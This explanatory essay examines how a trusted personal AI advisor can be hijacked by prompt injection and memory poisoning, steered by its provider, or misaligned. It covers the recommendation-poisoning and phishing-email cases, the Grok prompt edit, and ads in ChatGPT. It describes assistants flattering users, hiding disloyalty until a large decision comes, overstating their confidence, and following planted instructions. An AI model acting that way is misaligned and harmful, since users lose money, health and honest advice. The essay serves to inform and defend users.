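# When a fully trusted personal AI advisor is compromised or misaligned

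## What full trust in a personal AI advisor means and how the advisor can turn against its user

A personal AI advisor is an AI assistant, usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that one person regularly consults for advice and relies on to filter or judge information. Full trust in such an advisor means following its advice without checking it, even when the stakes are high. This trust saves people time and often serves them well. It becomes dangerous when the assistant works against its user because an outsider has hijacked it, the company that runs it steers it, or its training left it with aims that differ from the user's interests. Security researchers, psychologists, economists and philosophers have each studied parts of this problem, often under different names.

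Suppose a woman asks her assistant three questions in one week. She wants to know where to move savings from a low-interest account, whether to see a doctor about tightness in her chest when she climbs stairs, and whether to trust a text that appears to come from her bank and asks her to confirm a payment. Ten years ago she might have asked her brother-in-law about the savings, called a doctor's surgery about her chest, and checked the text by calling the number on the back of her bank card. Now one system answers all three questions, relying on the same trained habits and the same stored memory of her. If that system tends to tell people what they hope to hear, it tells her that an exciting fund suits her, that the tightness is probably stress, and that the message looks fine.

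Dividing questions among several sources would not improve the average answer, but it would make it much less likely that all the answers are bad. Suppose, for illustration, that one source in a hundred is bad and that a bad source answers every question badly. A user who asks three unrelated sources one question each has about a 3% chance of getting at least one bad answer, compared with 1% if she asks a single assistant all three. But the chance that all three answers are bad is one in a million with the unrelated sources and one in a hundred with the single assistant. When sources fail independently, a sound one can catch a bad one, as when a bank clerk asks why she is moving the money.

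Many people now ask such questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use chatbots. One in five adults uses them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports Gallup's finding that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. About three-quarters of adults had sought such guidance, so about 13 or 14% of all adults had asked an AI tool for it.

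None of these figures measures how many people act on AI advice without checking it. Only 3% of US adults told Gallup that they have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. This might mean that full trust is rare, or that people follow advice they would not vouch for in a survey.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The second reading is quite possible, because people can rely on a system without trusting it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, treat trust as a state of mind and reliance as an act, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce work. Despite its name, full trust describes how a person acts, so someone who thinks poorly of AI companies but moves her savings on a chatbot's advice, without a second opinion, has given the chatbot full trust.

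Calibrated trust, which means relying on the advisor only as far as it is reliable on the matter at hand, is healthier than full trust. A person can get this wrong by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and someone who rejects good advice loses a real benefit. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot helped people avoid the worse of two funds when it was instructed to promote the better one, and led them into the worse fund when it was instructed to promote that one instead. A calibrated user might accept her assistant's explanation of a fund fee without checking it, check its view of a particular fund, and call the bank about the text message whatever the assistant says.

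*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes research with Kathleen Mosier in the 1990s on what they called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, even when the aid is wrong. Mosier and colleagues described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In their best-known study, from 1992, an automated checklist in a flight simulator called for shutting down the engine that was not on fire; 75% of pilots did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

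*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), which recounts that study, divides the bias into a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence available to them, and a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Full trust in a personal advisor is mostly the weak form, since by definition the user does not look. Putting better evidence in front of people should help those who would otherwise never see it, but may do little for those who would defer to the machine regardless.

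People can follow a machine's wrong advice without having a high opinion of it. In one of Skitka's experiments, students worked with a monitoring aid that was right 94% of the time. They estimated its reliability at around 81 or 82%, and they knew that their gauges were always accurate. They still followed the aid rather than the gauges in about four of the six cases where it gave a wrong instruction.

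### Three routes from advisor to manipulator

The automated aids that Mosier and Skitka studied were merely fallible, whereas a manipulative advisor steers its user on purpose. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) follow the philosopher Robert Noggle in defining manipulation as covert influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. They ask whether the stated intent of a conversation (to help, to inform) differs from a hidden one (to upsell, to retain, to steer). A hidden objective is an aim that the advisor pursues in a conversation without telling the user.

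Some hidden objectives are benign. Shen and colleagues also gave some of their chatbots objectives such as encouraging people to seek support offline. An assistant can also pursue a hidden objective without saying anything false. For example, it might list the true merits of a sponsored fund and leave out a cheaper rival, selecting its reasons to serve someone else's interest. Whether this is manipulation is arguable, but either way the user doesn't get the recommendation she came for, one made on her behalf.

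**An outsider can hijack the assistant**, such as a fraudster who wants a transfer or a seller who wants a sale. The attacker usually uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it obeys them as if its user had given them. A longer-lasting version is memory poisoning, in which the attacker plants false facts or instructions in the assistant's stored memory that affect later conversations too.

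The attacker may not need to break into anything. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) shows that an outside business can redirect the recommendations of an otherwise benign assistant that offers unprompted suggestions, without seeing the user's private information or gaining new permissions. In all three test environments, this steering made authorisation of the business's target more likely. Extra detail in the offer could not make up for a poor match between the target and the user. The offers that succeed are therefore likely to be ones that seem to suit the user, and to her they look like apt suggestions from an assistant that knows her well. Other people have a fair chance of finding out, though, because the planted text has to be stored somewhere, and a security researcher, another victim or the provider's staff may come across it.

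**Steering by the provider.** Here, the company that runs the assistant steers the user toward its own goals. The hidden incentives that Shen and colleagues tested suggest possible motives: keeping users emotionally dependent, collecting sensitive details, selling sponsored products, and promoting a worldview. The company doesn't need to break in because it already controls the assistant.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes a lopsided relationship in which the developer can change the assistant's behaviour, persona and memory at will, while the user cannot inspect the training data or the company's evaluations and so cannot verify that the system works in her interest. She can adjust her settings, withhold information or leave, but none of these protects her from a choice the company made for reasons unrelated to her welfare. Lange argues that developers therefore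 owe users a fiduciary's duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour (a fiduciary is someone who, like a trustee, must act for another person's benefit). On his account, a general-purpose assistant qualifies once a person has used it for months and entrusted it with personal context, and a company can breach the duties even if no user is harmed. This is a moral argument that draws on legal doctrine, and the woman with the savings account cannot use it to tell whether her provider meets the standard.

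Unless someone discloses to the user that the advisor is an AI, has a paying sponsor or is trying to persuade her, she sees ordinary advice. Employees could know that the advice favours the company, and so could an auditor or regulator with access to the company's instructions and records. Outside researchers can check less reliably, by asking the same question from many accounts and looking for answers that favour the company's interests. A user with only one conversation has no other answers to compare.

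A compromised advisor is steered by its provider or an outsider, whereas nobody steers a **misaligned advisor**, and the outcome may be one that nobody wants. Developers commonly adjust a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to win approval at the expense of giving sound advice. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watchdog* that manipulative patterns can emerge from training, prompting or personalisation without any explicit design goal. They recall that OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that excessively validated users' harmful or delusional statements.

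The user of a misaligned advisor would probably see warm, fluent, confident answers. Misalignment is harder to discover than the other two routes because there is no planted text to find and no payer to trace, and the provider may know no more about it than the user does. Finding it requires testing the model itself or reading enough conversations to notice a pattern. Such tests are also needed to determine whether today's models acquire aims more complex than pleasing the user.

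Misalignment can become steering. Suppose a company trains an assistant on user satisfaction and unintentionally teaches it to discourage people from seeking second opinions. This is misalignment. If the company discovers the habit, sees that it keeps customers, and leaves it in place, the company has begun to steer. Lange's argument covers both stages, since he sees a conflict of loyalty wherever engagement or retention figures shape how a company optimises its assistant.

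### Error, flattery and hidden objectives

Suppose the assistant tells the woman that the tightness in her chest is probably stress. It may have misjudged the symptom. It may have inferred from her wording that she hoped it was stress, and agreed. Or it may have a hidden objective, perhaps to keep her talking to it, that a visit to the doctor would not serve. Her screen would show the same sentence in each case, so she cannot tell from one answer which kind of advisor she has.

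The direction of an advisor's mistakes over many answers reveals more about their cause than a single mistake does. Plain errors follow gaps in the model's knowledge and favour nobody in particular, though they can be hard to spot because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, language models state fabrications as confidently as facts. Flattery, or sycophancy, favours whatever the user already believes, so two people on opposite sides of a quarrel may each hear that they are right. A hidden objective steers users of every opinion towards the same conclusion, which benefits somebody or something other than the user. This is still imperfect evidence, because an honest advisor working from an outdated tax rule would also steer everybody the same way. A change in the advice when the sponsor changes is the clearest sign of a hidden objective.

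Flattery is the easiest of these to count. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 18% in those where the user pushed back. In stress tests on relationship advice, a later model had half its predecessor's rate, although Anthropic cannot say how much of the drop came from the new training data. The drop is encouraging news about flattery, but it is not evidence about hidden objectives. Making an advisor more knowledgeable and frank would not remove a hidden objective and might help the advisor pursue it.

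Studies often group these failures together. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested responses to five "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their interests. The five include sycophancy, brand bias, which serves a seller, and harmful generation, which can be a plain mistake. An average across the five shows how readily people go along with a chatbot, but shows little about any one cause. Belief shift, a common measure in experiments, is the change in a person's rating of a statement from before to after a conversation. It has the same limitation, because an honest mistake can change a belief as much as a paid promotion can.

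### When the advisor is also the check

The woman wants advice about her savings and her symptom, but she asks about the text message to protect herself from somebody else's deceit. People normally check a doubtful claim with a source they trust. If her trusted source is compromised, checking gives her the wrong answer and leaves her more confident than if she had asked nobody.

A protective advisor can also fail by staying silent. Skitka uses the term omission errors for cases where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the experiment with the monitoring aid, there were six events that the aid failed to announce. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students working without one missed 0.18. The aid still raised overall performance from about 84% correct responses to about 89%, so people had good reason to want it. But a user who leaves her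 advisor to watch for scams will tend to assume she is safe when it gives no warning, and she will have no advice to examine afterwards.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that human control requires both the power to override an assistant and the ability to notice when an override is necessary. Automation bias and sycophancy may both weaken the ability to notice. The paper also describes a "trust trap", in which users trust an assistant more when it fits them closely, and so use it more, which gives it more influence.

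The obvious remedy is to have a second system monitor the advisor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their monitor as a program separate from the chatbot, so that the system giving the advice does not also judge it. But a monitor needs trust and access to work, and anyone who takes control of it can exploit both. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026), a proposal for an assistant that handles people's privacy choices, acknowledges that vendors' incentives could capture such an agent, and that it would have to collect sensitive data about the person it protects. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite earlier research that found faulty monitors can draw people away from accurate information.

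A second check is most useful when it would fail for different reasons from the first. Another chatbot that reads the same poisoned web page may repeat the same bad advice, and another product built on the same model may share its trained habits. Calling the number printed on the back of the bank card is a better check, because neither the sender of the text message nor the company behind the assistant can change it.

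## Theory: why a good record does not prove that an advisor is loyal

A good record is strong evidence that an advisor is competent but much weaker evidence that it is loyal, because a disloyal advisor that wants to be believed later has a reason to give good advice now. Economists worked this out in the 1980s with human advisors in mind, and the reasoning also applies to software whose aims the user cannot see. This matters because people who follow an AI assistant without checking it often defend the habit by pointing to its record.

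### Sobel's friend and enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must repeatedly decide whether to believe an advisor whose motives she does not know. The advisor is either a friend, who wants what she wants and tells her the truth, or an enemy, who gains when she loses. In each round, the advisor learns a fact she needs and reports it truthfully or falsely. She acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. Some rounds matter much more than others.

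An enemy can gain from lying only once, because the lie shows the person he advises that he is an enemy, and she stops trusting him. He therefore compares what he could gain by lying now with what he could gain by staying credible and lying later. Suppose three decisions are coming, worth $100, $500 and $20,000. He tells the truth about the first two, because lying about either would lose him the chance at the $20,000. He lies about the third because nothing better is coming, but until then his advice is the same as a friend's.

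Sobel describes this as cashing in on a reputation. His theory also explains how long-term partnerships can survive without binding contracts, because even an enemy has to be useful for as long as he hopes to be believed.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a little uncertainty about players' motives to games in which reputation had seemed to play no part. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, closely follow this approach in a numerical example. A board fills a post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board sees a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. If it were filling the post for only one term, it would pick the safe candidate.

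Over five terms, the board picks the effective candidate for at least the first four. Even if he is hostile, he follows the board's policy for three terms, follows it with a probability of one half in the fourth, and follows his own policy in the fifth. The board's estimate of the chance that he is loyal stays at one in three through the first three terms, because a hostile candidate would behave just as well as a loyal one. The board first learns something in the fourth term, when good behaviour raises the estimate to one in two.

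The board's expected total is still much higher, at about 4.2 against 2.5 from the safe candidate. But the board knows when the good behaviour is likely to end, and the last term matters no more to it than the others. Someone who asks an assistant about train times for a year and then about her pension doesn't know when its good behaviour is likely to end, and her last question matters more than the earlier ones.

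An advisor who mainly listens can also benefit from waiting. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may or may not be able to observe a target's actions. A spy who can observe them waits so that the target will communicate more openly, then exploits that openness.

A good record is stronger evidence of loyalty if a disloyal advisor would have been tempted to betray the user along the way. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which the stakes rise at a pace that leaves a biased party indifferent, in each round, between behaving well and taking what it wants. A biased party sometimes gives in, so each good act is evidence that the party is not biased. In this model the party with hidden motives receives the advice, so the result applies to advisors only by analogy. It suggests that fifty good answers about recipes are very weak evidence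 that an advisor will be loyal when money is involved.

### What a biased advisor can credibly say

Sobel's enemy wants the opposite of what the listener wants, but most conflicts of interest are milder. A fund salesman may want his client to invest sensibly, but with somewhat more in his fund than is best for her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much a better-informed advisor like this can convey when he can make any claim without penalty and nobody can verify it, which economists call cheap talk. It shows that he can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The further his interests are from his client's, the less he can convey.

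Suppose the right share of a woman's savings to put into a stock fund is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Her advisor always prefers 10 percentage points more than is right for her, and she knows it. Suppose also that, for each of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance from the share they prefer. If she took his exact figures at face value, he would add 10 points. Once she learned to subtract 10, he would add 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

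He can credibly send only two messages. "Low" means that the right share is under 30%, and she invests 15%, the middle of that range. "High" means that it is over 30%, and she invests 65%, again the middle. He has no reason to lie about which range the share is in. When the right share is exactly 30%, he would like her to invest 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so he prefers to send "low" when the share is below 30% and "high" when it is above. If his bias were only 2 points, he could credibly distinguish five ranges, but if it were 25 points or more, he could tell her nothing she should believe.

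The message "low" goes against the advisor's interest, and it is also more precise than "high" because it covers 30 points instead of 70. So a salesman's advice to buy less deserves more weight than his advice to buy more.

All of this depends on her knowing how biased he is, which a hidden objective conceals. If she trusts him fully, he can name an exact figure that is 10 points too high, and she will invest that amount every time.

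*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies this line of work to AI agents. A user can do a task herself at a known cost, or pay a smaller fee to an agent that may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports one or the other. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or only wants fees, or whether it is competent. The paper proves that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in a two-round game. If the user believed the reports, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report, so the agent could bluff without penalty. A lie can therefore pass as an honest mistake, whereas in Sobel's model it exposes the enemy.

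An agent may also understate its confidence to avoid being hired for a hard job. The user sees how well it performs only if she hires it, so an agent that would probably fail can hide this and protect its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was told it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting eliminates 68% of what users could gain from delegating. Most of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, which users cannot recover however carefully they interpret them.

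### How much fifty good answers prove

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a record is worth. Let q be the chance, before any advice, that the advisor is hostile, and let b be the chance that a hostile advisor betrays the user on any one decision. Suppose that a loyal advisor always answers well. After n good answers, the chance that the advisor is hostile is

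q(1 − b)ⁿ / (q(1 − b)ⁿ + 1 − q)

The numerator is the chance that the advisor is hostile and has still behaved well n times. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the advisor is loyal.

If q = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the chance of hostility falls from 5% to about 0.027%, or roughly one in 3,700, after 50 good answers, because a hostile advisor of this kind would almost certainly have given itself away by then. But if a hostile advisor waits for a bigger prize, b is 0 for all the decisions so far, and the chance of hostility is still 5% after 50 or even 5,000 good answers.

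A disloyal advisor can have a spotless record without deliberately biding its time. If a planted instruction applies only to transfers above $10,000, or a sponsorship deal covers only pensions, the record stays spotless until the user makes such a transfer or asks about pensions.

The formula also overstates how much a good record proves, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the user can tell good advice from bad, which is often hard when the advice is about an investment fund or a medical symptom. If she would recognise only one betrayal in five, fifty apparently good answers from the advisor that betrays at random lower the chance that it is disloyal only to about 1.9%. Second, the formula assumes that the advisor stays the same, but an outsider who hijacks it benefits from all the trust it earned while it was loyal.

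What should she do with such a probability? Checking is worth it when

(chance of bad advice) × (loss) × (chance that the check catches it) > cost of checking

Suppose she could lose $20,000, and a check costs $50 and catches bad advice 60% of the time. Assume for simplicity that a hostile advisor would betray her on this decision. If there is a 5% chance that the advisor is hostile, the check saves her $600 on average, twelve times its cost. If the chance is 0.027%, the check saves her only about $3.25 on average, less than it costs, so she would be right to skip it.

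A user who assumes that hostile advisors betray at random would stop checking after 25 good answers. If her advisor is instead waiting for the $20,000 decision to betray her, checking is still worth $600 when she stops.

She can't know which kind she has, but the check can be worthwhile even if waiting is unlikely. If only one hostile advisor in twelve waits, the check still pays for itself on a $20,000 decision, however long the record. On a $500 decision it would save her at most $15, so she can skip it. With a 5% chance that the advisor is hostile, the check starts to pay for itself when the possible loss is about $1,700. The possible loss is therefore a better guide to when to check than the number of past successes. An advisor that knew her limit could stay just below it, but it would then have to take small sums and risk discovery each time.

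### Second opinions and shared faults

One check is to consult a second AI advisor. Suppose each advisor has a 5% chance of giving bad advice on the $20,000 decision. If they come from separate providers and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both give bad advice is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Now suppose they are two products built on one model, and four of the five percentage points come from faults in that model, which affect both products. The chance that both fail is then about 4%, sixteen times as high. If we assume any disagreement leads her to the right answer, a second opinion from a separate provider cuts her expected loss from $1,000 to $50. A second product built on the same model cuts it only to about $800.

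She can't easily tell whether the two advisors share a weakness by comparing their past answers. Competent advisors agree on most ordinary questions either way, so their agreement about train times is weak evidence of how they would fail on a pension question. Even assistants from separate providers may read the same doctored web pages, so 0.25% is the best case.

The direction of the advisors' biases also matters. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) extends the cheap-talk model to several advisors who may each observe the facts with some error. Even together, they cannot convey everything they know, but the listener does better with advisors whose biases are small and opposite. For example, an investor might consult a broker who earns commission on stock funds and a bank that wants her deposits. If the bank also recommends a fund, she has some evidence that it is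 a good choice, because the recommendation goes against the bank's interest.

### Vigilance and the unquestioning attitude

The economists' listener weighs her advisor's motives at every step, and Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that real people do something similar. They say humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and that communication would not have stayed worthwhile without them. They regard honesty as a bigger problem than competence. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so we might benefit from trusting their competence almost blindly. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and a speaker who wants a certain effect on a listener does best to choose whatever message will produce it, true or false.

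The rival view is that people believe what they hear by default and doubt it only when something prompts them. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues supported this view with experiments in which people read statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what the words meant. When Uri Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

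I find their other reply even stronger, and it is hard to rebut. If people trust until something looks wrong, they must already be watching for signs of trouble.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to barge into us, but we still monitor lightly where they are going and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. Vigilance can also mean remembering who has been wrong. They note that vervet and rhesus monkeys do not act on alarm calls from an animal that has given a series of false ones. Remembering past errors helps against an advisor that betrays its user one time in ten, but not against one that is still waiting to betray them for the first time.

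The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that to trust something, in one important sense, is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests each step. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. Beings with limited attention have to trust many things in this way, including their own memories, to get anything done. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) goes further and holds that we need a basic trust in people, objects and our own senses before we can form any justified beliefs. If so, nobody can check everything, because every check relies on something unchecked.

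Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without asking why. This saves them both trouble, but Nguyen acknowledges that Google, which stores the list, could change what they buy by adding or removing items. Someone who trusts in this way accepts a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, so they have little to re-examine later.

Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* began much of the modern debate about trust. She ties trust to other people's goodwill. For her, trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to ill will you don't expect from them. Nguyen illustrates her distinction between trust and mere reliance with a colleague who happens to walk past his door at 11:55 each day, which he uses as his cue to go and teach. Nguyen would have no complaint if the colleague didn't appear one day, but he could feel betrayed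 if the colleague had promised to knock.

Baier's account fits a compromised advisor well because a fraudster or the provider has exploited the user's trust. Misalignment may involve no ill will, so the account fits a misaligned advisor poorly. Nguyen's account covers that case because it allows that people can feel betrayed by a rope or by their own memory when something they had built into their lives stops working as it should. On both accounts, the user has accepted the risk without monitoring it.

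### Deferring to a better judge

There is a good argument for accepting the advisor's advice. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the advisor is right 89% of the time. If the user overrules it whenever she feels sure, she will usually swap a right answer for a wrong one. A user who knows she is the worse judge should defer, even when the advice seems odd to her.

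The argument depends on the advisor's errors being random. Suppose she faces twenty decisions, nineteen worth $100 each and one worth $20,000, and loses the full amount on any she gets wrong. An honest advisor that is right 95% of the time costs her about $1,100 on average. An advisor that gets the nineteen small decisions right and betrays her on the large one is also right 95% of the time, but costs her $20,000. The table compares three ways of using the advisor, with the same $50 check as before.

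| What she does | Expected loss, honest advisor | Expected loss, advisor that waits | Expected loss if 5% of advisors wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on her own judgement | $6,570 | $6,570 | $6,570 |
| Follows the advisor on everything | $1,095 | $20,000 | $2,040 |
| Follows it, but checks the $20,000 decision | $545 | $8,050 | $920 |

Even with a 5% chance of betrayal, she does better by following the advisor on everything than by relying on her own judgement, and this would remain true until the chance reached about 29%. But one check on the large decision more than halves the remaining loss and keeps almost all of the convenience.

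Someone who no longer thinks about whether her advisor is reliable, as Nguyen describes, will not pause at the twentieth decision to work out the value of checking the advice. She would have to set a rule beforehand, such as never moving more than a certain sum on the advisor's word alone.

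## Recorded cases of assistants steered by outsiders, providers and faulty training

There are now real cases of all three ways an advisor can become a manipulator. Companies have tried to plant recommendations in people's assistants, somebody rewrote the standing instructions of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to push a political topic, and OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that training had made far too agreeable. There is much better evidence about what went wrong with the assistants than about what happened to the people who relied on them.

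### Companies that plant themselves in an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that some of these requests also include an instruction to remember the company behind the page as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", and it is a commercial form of memory poisoning.

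The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal gangs, and one sold security products. Some prompts were only requests to treat the company as a source worth citing. The most aggressive ones loaded complete advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made code, which its makers market as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers.

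One click can affect later advice because many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations. A note might record that someone likes short answers or has a child with a nut allergy. The assistant uses these notes to answer new questions and treats them as the user's own preferences.

Suppose the woman with the savings account clicks such a button in March to avoid reading a long mortgage article on a finance blog. Her assistant summarises the article and also saves a note that the blog is her preferred source on money. In May she asks where to move her savings. She has forgotten the blog, but the assistant still has the note and favours whatever the blog recommends. Her own click put the instruction in the box where she types, so the assistant had little reason to treat it as somebody else's.

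Laboratory experiments confirm that planted memories can last. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes Princeton experiments on AI agents that manage cryptocurrency. One user planted a false payment rule in an agent's memory, and the agent later followed it when a different user asked for an ordinary transfer. Even the strongest models followed false memories more than half the time. Asking the user to confirm each payment helped little, because the agent offered the attacker's address as the default. These agents could spend money and shared one memory across many users, so the attack success rates don't apply to a personal assistant that only gives advice.

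Microsoft's researchers counted attempts, so we cannot tell from their data how often the method works. They do not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone made a different decision as a result. Fifty distinct prompts might have reached fifty people or several million. Effects varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft notes that several behaviours reported earlier no longer work in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a planted supplier is hypothetical. However, the count covers only links that passed through email, so it misses those that people only clicked on websites.

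An ordinary user could have noticed by hovering over the button to see the full link, or by checking the settings page where most assistants list their stored memories, but few people do either. Nobody knows how long the planted notes lasted. An entry can stay until the user deletes it, and deleting it may not undo the damage.

Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This might expose a weak justification, but a poisoned assistant may cite the planted source.

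### Emails written for the reader and the reader's assistant

An assistant that summarises someone's inbox also reads the scam emails in it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign that the email security company Barracuda described in October 2026. The sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get through spam filters. It included a locked attachment for the human reader, with the password in the body of the message, and hidden instructions that could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent.

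The two parts reinforce each other, because a recipient who overlooks the email may open it after her assistant puts it at the top of her list. In another example from Barracuda, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who acted on the summary would have wired money to the attacker.

The reader can't see the hidden text, but she could have caught the first email by opening it and looking closely. The sender and recipient were the same mailbox, and the password came with the file it unlocked, so it protected nothing. A summary can easily leave out both clues and so reassure someone who relies on her assistant to spot scams.

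Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no confirmed victims or losses. Barracuda and Microsoft both sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in publicising them, which is a reason for caution about how common the attacks are but hardly a reason to doubt that they exist. Barracuda advises, among other things, having a person approve every payment and every change to a supplier's details, which would work even if the assistant had been completely fooled.

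### The change to Grok's instructions

The company that runs an assistant writes its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. One edit to the prompt can change the answers every user gets.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began responding to unrelated questions on the social network X by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about violence against white people there. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. This lasted a few hours. Grok's developer, xAI, later said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

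According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that whoever changed Grok's prompt had bypassed its review process for such changes, and it promised new checks on its employees. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

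By xAI's account, this was not company policy, but that made no difference to users, because the instruction came through the company's own controls and applied to everyone who asked Grok a question on X.

Users noticed immediately because the answers were so far off topic. A more careful instruction might have applied only to questions about South Africa, and the results would have looked like ordinary answers. Someone who asked about South African politics that day had much less reason to be suspicious than the baseball podcast did.

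When asked directly, Grok replied that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas and that its purpose was to give factual answers, according to a CNBC report cited by eWeek. An assistant that nobody had tampered with would give the same answer, so the reply isn't evidence either way.

xAI has since published Grok's system prompts. This lets outsiders look for slanted instructions, which is more than users of most assistants could do at the time of the incident. It works only if the published prompt is the one in use, and it cannot reveal a slant that comes from training.

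### Advertising arrives in chat assistants

Advertising gives a provider a lasting reason to steer its users, and in 2026 it reached ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 9 February that adults in the United States on the free and low-cost Go plans would start to see ads. By the end of August, ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, the ads had reached 89 countries.

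OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate from answers, and that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. In the February test, it also kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics. It gave health, mental health and politics as examples but did not mention personal finance. So no ad should have appeared beneath the woman's question about her chest, but one might have appeared beneath her question about savings.

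A user can discount an ad she recognises, but she can't judge whether the answer above it would have been the same without advertisers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from answers. One model reads the conversation and nominates ads, and an auction sets their placement and price. Both steps use different models and code from the system that writes the replies. This should keep a high bid from influencing an answer, but it would not prevent a company from training its answering model to suit advertisers, if it chose to.

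In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak reassurance for users, because trust would also hold steady if the answers had changed without anyone noticing.

The journalist John Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, called the first ads "harmless enough" but doubted that the format would stay so modest, noting that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. According to the Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chats.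 OpenAI's advertising rules also let it remove ads that could be mistaken for part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's promise about answers has not changed, but users now have to keep track of which chatbot is meant to serve them.

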